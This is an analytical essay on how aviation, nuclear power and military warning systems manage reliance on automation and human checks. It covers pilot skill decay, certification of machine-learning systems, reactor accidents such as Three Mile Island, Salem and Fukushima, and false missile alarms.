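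Studies of airline pilots partly support Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. In 2010, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues reported that how well 66 airline pilots flew by hand was related to how much they had done so recently. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 pilots in 2016 and found that recent practice mattered more than total experience. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, generally did worse than short-haul pilots.

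Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues found in 2014 that practice affects some skills more than others. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who said they let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The sample was small, but the pilots' difficulty resembles that of the Air France 447 crew, who could move the controls but did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

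In 2013 the FAA responded with a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and its European counterpart gave similar advice. The same year the FAA adopted a rule that required airline pilots to practise full stalls, recovery from extreme attitudes and manual flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

The simulator training probably does more to prevent another Air France 447 than the extra hand-flying. Suppose a long-haul pilot makes eight flights a month, handles the controls on half of them and flies by hand for six minutes each time. That pilot gets 24 minutes of practice a month, nearly all of it near airports, in good weather and with every instrument working. More hand-flying at cruising height would better resemble the emergency, but aircraft there are only 1,000 feet apart vertically and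 rules generally require an autopilot. A simulator can reproduce the failure safely, though pilots who expect a test may react better than pilots surprised at night over an ocean.

### Approving systems that learn from data

Machine learning doesn't fit this process well. Developers show the software many labelled pictures of runways and other scenes, and training adjusts millions of numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes out how to recognise a runway. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline*, safety assurance in this field "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

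Engineers of conventional software break requirements into smaller ones until each piece of code has a stated purpose. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that such requirements may not fully describe how a system trained on data will behave. An engineer can require the system to find the runway in rain, but can't identify which learned parameters enable it to do so. Training data partly takes the place of written requirements, so a gap in the data can have the same effect as a missing requirement.

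Testing every statement in the code also reveals much less about a neural network than about an ordinary program. An ordinary program might have a rule that sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up, and testers can check each condition separately. A typical neural network puts every picture through the same multiplications and additions, so one picture of a runway can run nearly all the code without showing whether the system will recognise the next runway.

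Testers can instead try many more pictures. If the system made no errors on 100,000 independent, representative pictures, the 3/n rule would put its error rate below about 3 in 100,000. With a camera supplying one picture a second, that rate still allows an error about every nine hours. Combining pictures would remove some errors, but not those that fog or an unfamiliar runway causes in many pictures in a row.

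Updates are also harder to approve. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that adaptation may weaken a system's original safety. Approving one version of a learning system gives little assurance about how it will behave a month later, so the FAA wants safety assurance to be part of the learning process or the environment in which it operates.

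A learned system may need frequent retraining, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the update. Unmanned Airspace quotes the FAA as saying that having to show each revision is safe limits how often developers can update a system. For example, if a retrained system must complete 30,000 new trials without a failure, at one a minute, testing takes about three weeks, which leaves little time for other work if updates are monthly.

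The agencies have not settled on a complete replacement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates current verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

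EASA has gone further in drafting detailed specifications. It sorts AI by how much it leaves to people:

| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person with information or decisions |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

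In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for Levels 1 and 2. They cover supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA plans to extend the framework later to other kinds of AI, including generative AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) describes a second proposal, due in 2026, that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

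Under this approach, developers have to state where the system may operate, show that their data represents those conditions, test how the system handles new or disturbed inputs, and monitor it after approval. The hazard assessment is still required, and developers can still put a simple monitor around a complex system.

EASA wants the amount of evidence required to depend on both the risk and how much people rely on the AI. A tool may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people use the output in safety-related work without that check, EASA says the tool should meet a qualification standard that matches the risk. This gives developers an incentive to claim that a person checks everything. EASA recognises that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.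 To answer that for a new system, developers will need the kind of test Boeing left out, in which ordinary crews face the real failure with all its alerts.

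## How nuclear power manages reliance on automation

A reactor can shut down in an emergency, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and its pilot may have only seconds to deal with a failure. Reactor designers can therefore rely on people much less in the first minutes. But the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of its full-power heat just after shutdown and about half a per cent a day later, and it will melt if nothing carries that heat away.

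### Five levels of defence

Nuclear engineers follow a principle called defence in depth. They provide several levels of protection and design each one on the assumption that the level before it has failed. Nuclear Engineering International lists the five levels that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for the industry, recommends:

| Level | Aim | Example |
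|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | Wide safety margins, good maintenance |
| 2 | Detect and control departures that occur | A controller that reduces power when a reading drifts |
| 3 | Prevent damage to the core | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit the effects of a severe accident | A sealed containment building |
| 5 | Limit the harm from released radiation | Evacuation |

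According to the IAEA, no single human error or equipment failure at one of the five levels of defence in depth should endanger the next level. This is hard to achieve because all five may depend on the same staff, electricity supply and site. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives inspectors a way to find gaps by listing what could threaten each safety function and how. The list can show missing protections, but not how often the existing ones would fail together.

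### An event tree

Engineers estimate that frequency by probabilistic risk assessment. American regulators published the first full assessment for power reactors in 1975. The analyst chooses an initiating event, such as a loss of the water that normally carries heat away, and draws a tree that branches at each protection according to whether it works or fails. The probabilities for equipment come from records and from fault trees, which work back from a failure such as "no pump starts" to the broken parts that could cause it. Estimates of human error come from human reliability analysis.

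Suppose an invented reactor loses its normal cooling water once a year. Two paths through the tree lead to core damage:

| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Automatic shutdown fails, and operators don't shut down by hand | 1 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Shutdown works, but backup pumps fail, and operators don't start emergency cooling in time | 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 | 2 in 100,000 |
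| Total | | 3 in 100,000 |

The reactor would suffer core damage about once in 33,000 years. That meets the American goal of at most once in 10,000 years, but a real assessment would have to add the results for many other initiating events. The table also leaves out the probabilities of success, which are close to 1, and assumes that failure to shut down always damages the core.

Each probability depends on the earlier events in its path. If the electrical fault that stops the backup pumps also blanks most of the control-room displays, operators might fail half the time instead of once in 50. The second path then leads to core damage once in 2,000 years, and the total rises seventeenfold to 51 in 100,000 a year. An analyst who used the operators' average error rate would miss this increase, just as a second checker's average error rate is too low once the first checker has failed.

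### Half an hour without the operators

The biggest difference between reactors and cockpits is that fast protective actions at a reactor have to be automatic. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that a plant should stay safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without any help from its operators. They may do something useful sooner, but the safety analysis does not rely on it. By contrast, Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to act immediately.

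The IAEA gives 30 minutes as an example of the minimum time before a safety analysis can rely on operators to act in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. Western European regulators also use 30 minutes but count from the fault, while the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation counts from when the plant alerts the operators. In the United States, a 1984 standard set times for deciding whether an action could be left to operators or needed an automatic system. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time for each action.

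The 30 minutes is a design rule that forces engineers to provide large enough automatic systems, such as a tank with enough water for the whole period. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a study of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet know what has happened. ONR lets analysts assume a much faster response in simple cases, such as a crane driver who only has to stop the crane when an alarm sounds.

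The rule applies to the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. Probabilistic assessments instead use the best available estimate of what people would do, so the event tree above could include some chance that operators respond early.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) roughly estimated the advantage of automation in 1982, when it considered a time rule of its own. *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those figures, automation makes an early action 100 times more reliable but a later one only ten times more reliable. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training and procedures had dealt with the concern.

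ONR's guide also says that operators should be able to start a safety system early if they see the need, but should not be able to switch it off while it is working correctly and the plant still needs it.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened on the pressuriser, the tank that regulates reactor pressure. The reactor shut down automatically within about ten seconds. The valve should have closed soon afterwards, but it stuck open.

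A light on the control panel came on when the valve received electrical power to open and went out when the power stopped. When it went out, the operators believed that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. According to the NRC, they did not know that cooling water was escaping through the valve as steam, even as alarms rang and warning lights flashed.

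They missed a second problem. The emergency feedwater pumps had started, but closed valves blocked the flow. The Online Ethics Center describes two lights that showed the valves were closed, one covered by a yellow maintenance tag and the other overlooked by the operator. No one opened the valves for about eight minutes. Investigators concluded that the delay did little to damage the core, but it took up the operators' attention.

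Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started pumps that injected emergency cooling water. This was the right response, but the operators soon reduced the flow. No gauge showed how much water was in the reactor, so they judged by the level in the pressuriser, which was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up towards the open valve. Their training had stressed that they must not let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control.

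As a result, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, about 700 gallons of cooling water a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, while the pumps were adding only 50. The reactor was therefore losing a net total of over 750 gallons a minute.

Other instruments could have led the operators to the valve. The pipe beyond it was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so they expected a high temperature. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main one. When the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, the operators turned them off. After about two hours and 20 minutes, a newly arrived supervisor suspected the relief valve, and an operator closed a second valve behind it. By then much of the core was above the water,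 and about half the core melted.

The containment building held in most of the radiation. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* reports no injuries or deaths, and a release too small to have discernible direct effects on the health of people nearby. The institute represents the nuclear industry, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but most independent studies have reached a similar one.

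The operators relied too much on the light and not enough on the emergency cooling. A light connected to the valve's actual position would probably have prevented the accident, as would leaving the injection pumps alone. Both changes were possible beforehand, because in September 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut back the injection. That reactor was at low power, and the operators found the valve in about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers then urged the company to warn its customers not to cut back the water too soon, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

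### Changes in the control room

Operators at Three Mile Island had trained on the manufacturer's simulator, which could not reproduce falling pressure with a rising pressuriser level. After the accident, plants began to install simulators that copied their own control rooms, so crews could practise with the displays they would use in an emergency. Owners also reviewed their control rooms, added signals that showed whether relief valves were actually open, and grouped the most important readings.

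Emergency procedures also changed. The earlier ones were based on events, so operators had to work out what had broken before they could find the right instructions. The newer symptom-based procedures start from the condition of the reactor. If the coolant is too close to boiling, for example, the crew keeps the injection pumps running, whatever the cause. At Three Mile Island, following that instruction would have kept the core covered even if nobody had found the stuck valve.

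American plant owners also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It sends teams that include staff from other plants to watch crews at work, and reports privately to the owner. Its ratings affect what plants pay for insurance, and owners have a reason to correct each other's carelessness because an accident at one plant hurts them all. But peer inspection can fail. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had been eating through the thick steel of the reactor's lid for years, leaving a hole where only a thin inner lining held the pressure.

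### Shutting down by hand at Salem

On 22 February 1983, operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey shut down a reactor by hand after its automatic shutdown system failed. The reactor was starting up, at 20 per cent power, when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled two circuit breakers to open, either of which would have cut the power holding up the control rods and let them drop into the core. Neither breaker opened, and the operators intervened about three seconds later.

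A later NRC analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, explains that operators shut the reactor down manually because the water level was falling. The investigation then focused on the reasons for the manual shutdown, and nobody noticed that the breakers had failed. Computer data had recorded the failure, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The owners restarted the plant. Three days later, at 12 per cent power, both breakers failed again, and operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then.

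Automatic shutdown failed because the signal cut power to only one device in each breaker, and that device's latch had jammed. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Manual shutdown worked because the switch also powered a separate coil that could open the breaker. Without that coil, even alert operators might have used the switch and got no result. The plant later connected the automatic signal to the coil as well.

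The NRC's event tree for Salem shows how strongly the two breakers depended on each other. It put the usual chance of the first one failing at 1.5 in 1,000, but the chance of the second also failing was then 19 per cent. Together they would fail about 3 times in 10,000 demands, more than 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. Since both had actually failed, the analysts set that probability to 1 and asked what might have followed:

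**1/10 chance that operators don't shut down × 2.3% chance of core damage = 2.3 in 1,000**

If the numbers are right, the two events together had nearly a 1 in 200 chance of damaging the core. The 1 in 10 figure for the operators was a standard value, not a measurement of Salem's crew. The model also assumed more demanding conditions than a reactor at such low power might face.

Regulators had worried about shutdown failures for almost 20 years before the two at Salem. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a decade of competing studies by the NRC and the industry, and three shutdown failures in June 1980. In the NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), an official admitted that nobody had tested how long breakers like Salem's would last.

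In 1984 the NRC required plants to install equipment that would work even if the normal shutdown system failed. Reactors from some manufacturers had to have a second, different way of inserting the control rods. Westinghouse reactors, including Salem's, needed separate equipment to start backup cooling and stop the turbine, but not a second shutdown system.

Salem supports the part of ONR's rule that lets operators start protection early, and Three Mile Island supports the part that stops them from switching it off. The rule assumes that the protective action is safe. At Chernobyl in 1986, where the crew had disabled several protections for a test, pressing the emergency shutdown button briefly increased the power in part of the core because the control rods were badly designed. Dividing the work differently between people and automation would not have fixed that design flaw.

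### One flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started up to power the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site. The buildings for Units 1 to 4 of the plant's six reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the water flooded generators, switchboards and batteries.

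One flood disabled nearly all of the generators and batteries, which an event tree might treat as separate barriers. If a flood that reaches them comes once in 1,000 years, adding another generator in the same basement won't reduce the risk from it, but moving one to higher ground will. An air-cooled generator in a higher building survived and kept two other reactors at the site cool. The owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not built defences against one.

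The flood also disabled most of the instruments the operators needed. Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. When the condenser's control circuits lost power, they closed valves on its pipes, a fail-safe response that the designers had meant for a broken pipe. Managers believed for hours that the condenser was still working. That evening, a gauge that workers had reconnected to temporary power showed the water level above the fuel, although later analyses suggest the fuel was already exposed.

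Three cores melted, and authorities moved more than 100,000 people out of the area. Defence in depth did not prevent this because a single cause disabled several levels of protection at once. Regulators in many countries then required portable pumps and generators, which crews can store away from the reactor and connect when fixed equipment fails. Using them takes people and time, so they work best if the fixed systems last long enough for crews to set them up.

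### Software in every channel

A digital protection system typically has several channels that measure the reactor's condition separately and vote on whether to shut it down. This protects against a broken sensor, but if all the channels run the same program, one mistake in it can cause them all to vote wrongly.

Since 1993, American regulators have required designers to assume, for each accident the plant must withstand, that the shared software fails in every channel. The designers then work out whether anything else would keep the public safe. If nothing would, they must add a different means of doing the job. Operators must have displays and manual controls that don't depend on the failed software. In 2023, the NRC also began allowing applicants to use risk assessments to justify other solutions.

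The analysis assumes the software does nothing to stop that accident, so nobody has to prove that it fails less than once in a million demands. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and a second with no software. In 2009, British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected to the design of a newer reactor, the EPR, because its control and safety systems were too closely connected. The British version then got a backup that uses no computers. Such backups cost money and can shut a plant down by mistake, but a needless shutdown does far less harm at a reactor than in an aircraft engine.

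### What regulators say about AI

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and they doubt that testing alone can give any significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. They suggest surrounding the AI with simpler conventional systems that limit its outputs, so that safety doesn't depend on the AI being right. Where no conventional system could prevent serious harm, they say using AI would be very hard to justify.

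Nuclear regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. An AI that helps engineers design a safety system can do great harm if its mistake goes unnoticed, but there is time to check the design. An AI that controls a protection system may leave no time for a check. They also warn that operators may stop watching an AI that usually works, and so stop being an effective backup.

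Even an AI with no direct role in safety can increase risk. Their example is a program that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. If its advice leads to more turbine failures, the reactor has to shut down more often, and each shutdown places another demand on the protection system. In the event tree above, two losses of cooling water a year instead of one would double the frequency of core damage, from 3 to 6 in 100,000, even if every protection remained equally reliable.

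The NRC sounds more relaxed about its rules. According to its web page on preparing for AI, a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides found them generally sufficient for the technology. But *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, for example where they assume that a person will perform an action. The working group ranked new regulations among its least preferred remedies. These findings don't contradict the joint paper, because a rule that requires proof of reliability can cover AI even if nobody knows how to provide that proof.

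The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency tested these ideas in an exercise on a mock case, in which AI looked for anomalies in a plant's live data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants considered using such a system to justify running the plant closer to its limits. They insisted on keeping diverse and redundant barriers, and concluded that explaining the AI's output was not enough for the riskier uses. That caution seems right, because an owner who reduces the safety margin on the AI's advice is relying on the AI even if it doesn't operate any controls.

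British work was also exploratory. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) completed a seven-month project with industry on AI that interprets images and classifies data. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. ONR's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), prepared for the regulator, describes the maturity of AI technologies as low.

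American rules may change soon, because the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). According to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency is already replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September. The new term covers the same technologies, so it may refer to an ordinary program that sorts a plant's maintenance reports.

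### What the record can show

By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents at large commercial plants had severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident in 6,700 reactor-years. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 2,300 and one in 32,000. Even if every reactor had exactly met the American goal of one in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about one in three.

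The core-damage rate also depends on what is counted. Fukushima was one accident but damaged three cores, so counting cores instead of accidents gives a total of five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. This is arguably the fairer comparison with the American goal, which applies to each reactor, but the usual statistics assume that reactors fail independently, and a single tsunami disabled all three at Fukushima. Including small early reactors, such as the Fermi demonstration plant that partly melted in 1966, would make the record look worse.

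The United States has had no core-damage accident at a power plant since Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the rate is below about one accident in 1,500 reactor-years. Confirming the goal of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 300 years with 100 reactors. Simulators, better procedures and peer inspection may have worked, but the clean record would be quite likely even if they had achieved little. At the worldwide rate of one accident in 6,700 reactor-years, the chance of none in 4,500 is about 50 per cent.

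Near misses provide more evidence because there are many more of them. The NRC analyses events like Salem's to estimate how close each came to damaging a core, so the industry can learn from failures that hurt nobody. But those estimates rely on the same event trees and can include only near misses that somebody noticed. Salem's first breaker failure would not have been counted if the breakers had not failed again three days later.

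## Military warning systems and the limits of careful organisations

Missile-warning systems are designed to detect a nuclear missile attack, which has never happened. Radars and satellites send data to computers, and officers have a few minutes to judge whether an alarm is real. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take only ten minutes. Unlike reactor operators, warning officers have no fail-safe option, because acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war and ignoring a real one could leave their country unable to respond.

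Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether any organisation, however careful, can run a system like this for long without a disaster.

### Why Perrow expected accidents

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts technologies by how tightly coupled and how interactively complex they are. Trouble can spread quickly in a tightly coupled system. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mix-up in one department can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow put nuclear plants, chemical plants and military early warning among the technologies with both properties.

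In such a system, two or more small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and do great damage before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called this a normal accident because it follows from the way the system is built, not because it happens often.

Perrow argued that better management can't remove the risk, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. People who run a complex system need freedom to improvise, since only those on the spot can see what is odd about a failure. But if the system is also tightly coupled, they need to follow central orders exactly, since they have no time to improvise and a local fix may do damage elsewhere. Extra safety devices don't remove the risk either, because they can make the system harder to understand. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

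The sociologist Andrew Hopkins replied in 2001 that even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, does not fit the theory, because the manufacturer had not passed on its own engineer's warning after the Davis-Besse incident, and a better-run company could have prevented the accident. This explains Three Mile Island well, but Perrow could accept it and still expect some other combination of failures to cause an accident eventually.

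Even if a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, it matters how soon it is likely to happen. A system with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year has about a 40 per cent chance of one within 50 years. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance over the same period is 0.05 per cent. Both systems will fail if people run them forever, but it might be reasonable to accept only the second. Perrow's theory can help identify which technologies to worry about, but it doesn't estimate how often they will fail.

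### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to be doing what Perrow thought impossible. They observed work on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at an electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. The psychologist Karl Weick joined them for some of this research.

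On a carrier, aircraft land about a minute apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and sailors, many of them barely 20. The researchers found that the formal hierarchy loosened when the work sped up and returned when it slowed. During the busy periods, even a junior sailor could stop a landing if something on the deck looked wrong. Several people followed each landing over separate communication links and spoke up if what they heard didn't match what they saw. Air traffic controllers similarly gathered behind a colleague who was handling too many aircraft.

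These findings directly answered Perrow's dilemma, since the same organisation was centralised at some times and decentralised at others. Weick added in 1987 that a strong shared culture lets people make their own decisions while still choosing much as their superiors would have. In an often-repeated example, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted the airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

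Perrow's side had two main replies. They argued that air traffic control is less tightly coupled than it looks, because aircraft are spaced widely apart. They also argued that the Berkeley group had chosen organisations with good records, so it couldn't show that organisations with bad records lacked the same habits. La Porte answered that the group had never claimed to have a recipe for avoiding accidents, and was describing how some organisations managed to do very well and what that required of them. This makes the group's position easier to defend, but less useful to someone deciding whether an organisation will be safe enough.

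Aircraft carrier crews can also learn from their work faster than warning officers can. A crew may handle dozens of landings in a day and see at once whether each one went well. Warning officers can rehearse an attack, but every alarm they have faced outside exercises has been false, so nobody knows how well they would recognise a true one.

### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on America's nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He thought high-reliability theory should do well here because the country's leaders badly wanted to avoid an accidental war, paid for plenty of backup systems, and could drill and discipline their staff in ways that a private company can't. But he found many more dangerous incidents in the military's records than he had expected.

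On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal to take off, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive out to stop them. This is the kind of accident Perrow had in mind, because no planner would have listed this combination of events in advance.

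Sagan also found that a backup had created a new danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if communications failed, its crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but an explosion that destroyed the radar would have looked very much like the start of an attack.

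Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better, though he accepted that no accidental war had occurred. La Porte objected in 1994 that Sagan had tested a theory nobody held, because the Berkeley group had not claimed that good habits would prevent every failure.

### Three false alarms

The best-known false alarms had different causes, and people recognised them in different ways:

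| Date | What the computers reported | Cause | What people checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Test data in the live system | Radars and satellites |
| 3 June 1980 | Missiles in changing numbers | A faulty chip | Other displays, then radars and satellites |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Expectations of a real attack |

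The 1979 alarm began when data for a simulated attack, often described as a training tape, got into the live computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs missile warning. The attack appeared on screens there, at the Pentagon, and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

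This safeguard worked because the stations' own data had not passed through the computer that contained the test. More screens connected to that computer would all have shown the same false attack.

In 1980, a fault developed in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other headquarters. The equipment constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, to show that the line was working. A chip that cost less than a dollar failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Screens at bomber headquarters showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers made no sense, the displays at different headquarters disagreed, NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and the sensor stations had reported no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later, while engineers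 were still looking for it.

The Soviet alarm of 1983 was harder to check. Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty when a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles so far away. Petrov decided the alarm was false, partly because he didn't trust the new system and partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but in Petrov's own accounts, he telephoned them and reported a malfunction.

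Petrov was right, but his reasoning, that a real attack would be large, was less dependable than the checks in 1979 and 1980. An American attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership by surprise might have started with a few missiles. Someone who used the same rule in 1979 would have believed the test data, because whoever wrote the test had made the attack look realistic.

The record on learning from false alarms is also mixed. Sagan describes an earlier alarm, on 28 October 1962, when a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. Seventeen years later, test data caused the far larger alarm at NORAD. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site only after this second alarm had become public and caused considerable embarrassment. After the chip failure, it also added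 checks for corrupted messages.

### What near misses can show

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that American officers had evaluated 147 alarms as possible attacks within 18 months. One could argue from this record that the system is safe, because people caught every false alarm, or that it is dangerous, because there were so many.

Counting alarms is surprisingly little help in estimating the chance of war. By the 3/n rule, 147 alarms without a war show that fewer than about 2 per cent of such alarms lead to war. But at nearly 100 alarms a year, that would still allow two wars a year. Observing 18 months without a war gives the same limit, even if the alarms are ignored.

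The longer record is only a little more informative. Two or more countries have had nuclear weapons for over 75 years without a nuclear war between them, which puts the yearly chance of one below about 4 per cent, if that chance has been constant. But even at 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for 75 years would be only 47 per cent, so we can't tell from the record whether we have been safe or moderately lucky. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to study it if a war had killed everyone.

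Near misses are more useful for finding out which barriers failed and which remained than for estimating the chance of war. An analyst could start from the 1979 alarm, as the NRC's analysts started from Salem's failed breakers, but would need to know how likely a president is to launch missiles because of a false warning, and there is no data on that. Experts disagree even about how close the 1983 false alarm came to causing war. The Russian nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig doubts that it came close, because Soviet commanders would have wanted more than a satellite warning before launching.

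The chance that a false alarm starts a war probably also varies greatly with the political situation. Suppose a country has a serious false alarm once every two years. In calm times, officers mistake one in 50 of these alarms for an attack, and leaders who are warned of an attack launch one time in 20, so one alarm in 1,000 starts a war. In a crisis, officers mistake one in five and leaders launch one time in four, so one alarm in 20 starts a war. If the country spends one week a year in crisis, that week carries about as much risk as the rest of the year combined.

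How officers handled a long series of false alarms in calm times would be very weak evidence of how they would perform in a crisis. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when neither side had much reason to expect an attack. Petrov's came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, so his superiors might have been more willing to believe it.

### When the machine is wrong and when the crew is

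The nuclear alarms ended without harm, but two air defence cases, involving opposite mistakes, show what happens when the last check fails.

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew received no signal identifying it as friendly, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and thought the missile was heading for them, so they fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April another unit fired at what its system had identified as a ballistic missile, and the interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

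In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions within reach of some 60 units. This gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very low error rate per encounter could produce several shootdowns. The designers had built Patriot for a war with many more enemy missiles, in which firing quickly would have made more sense.

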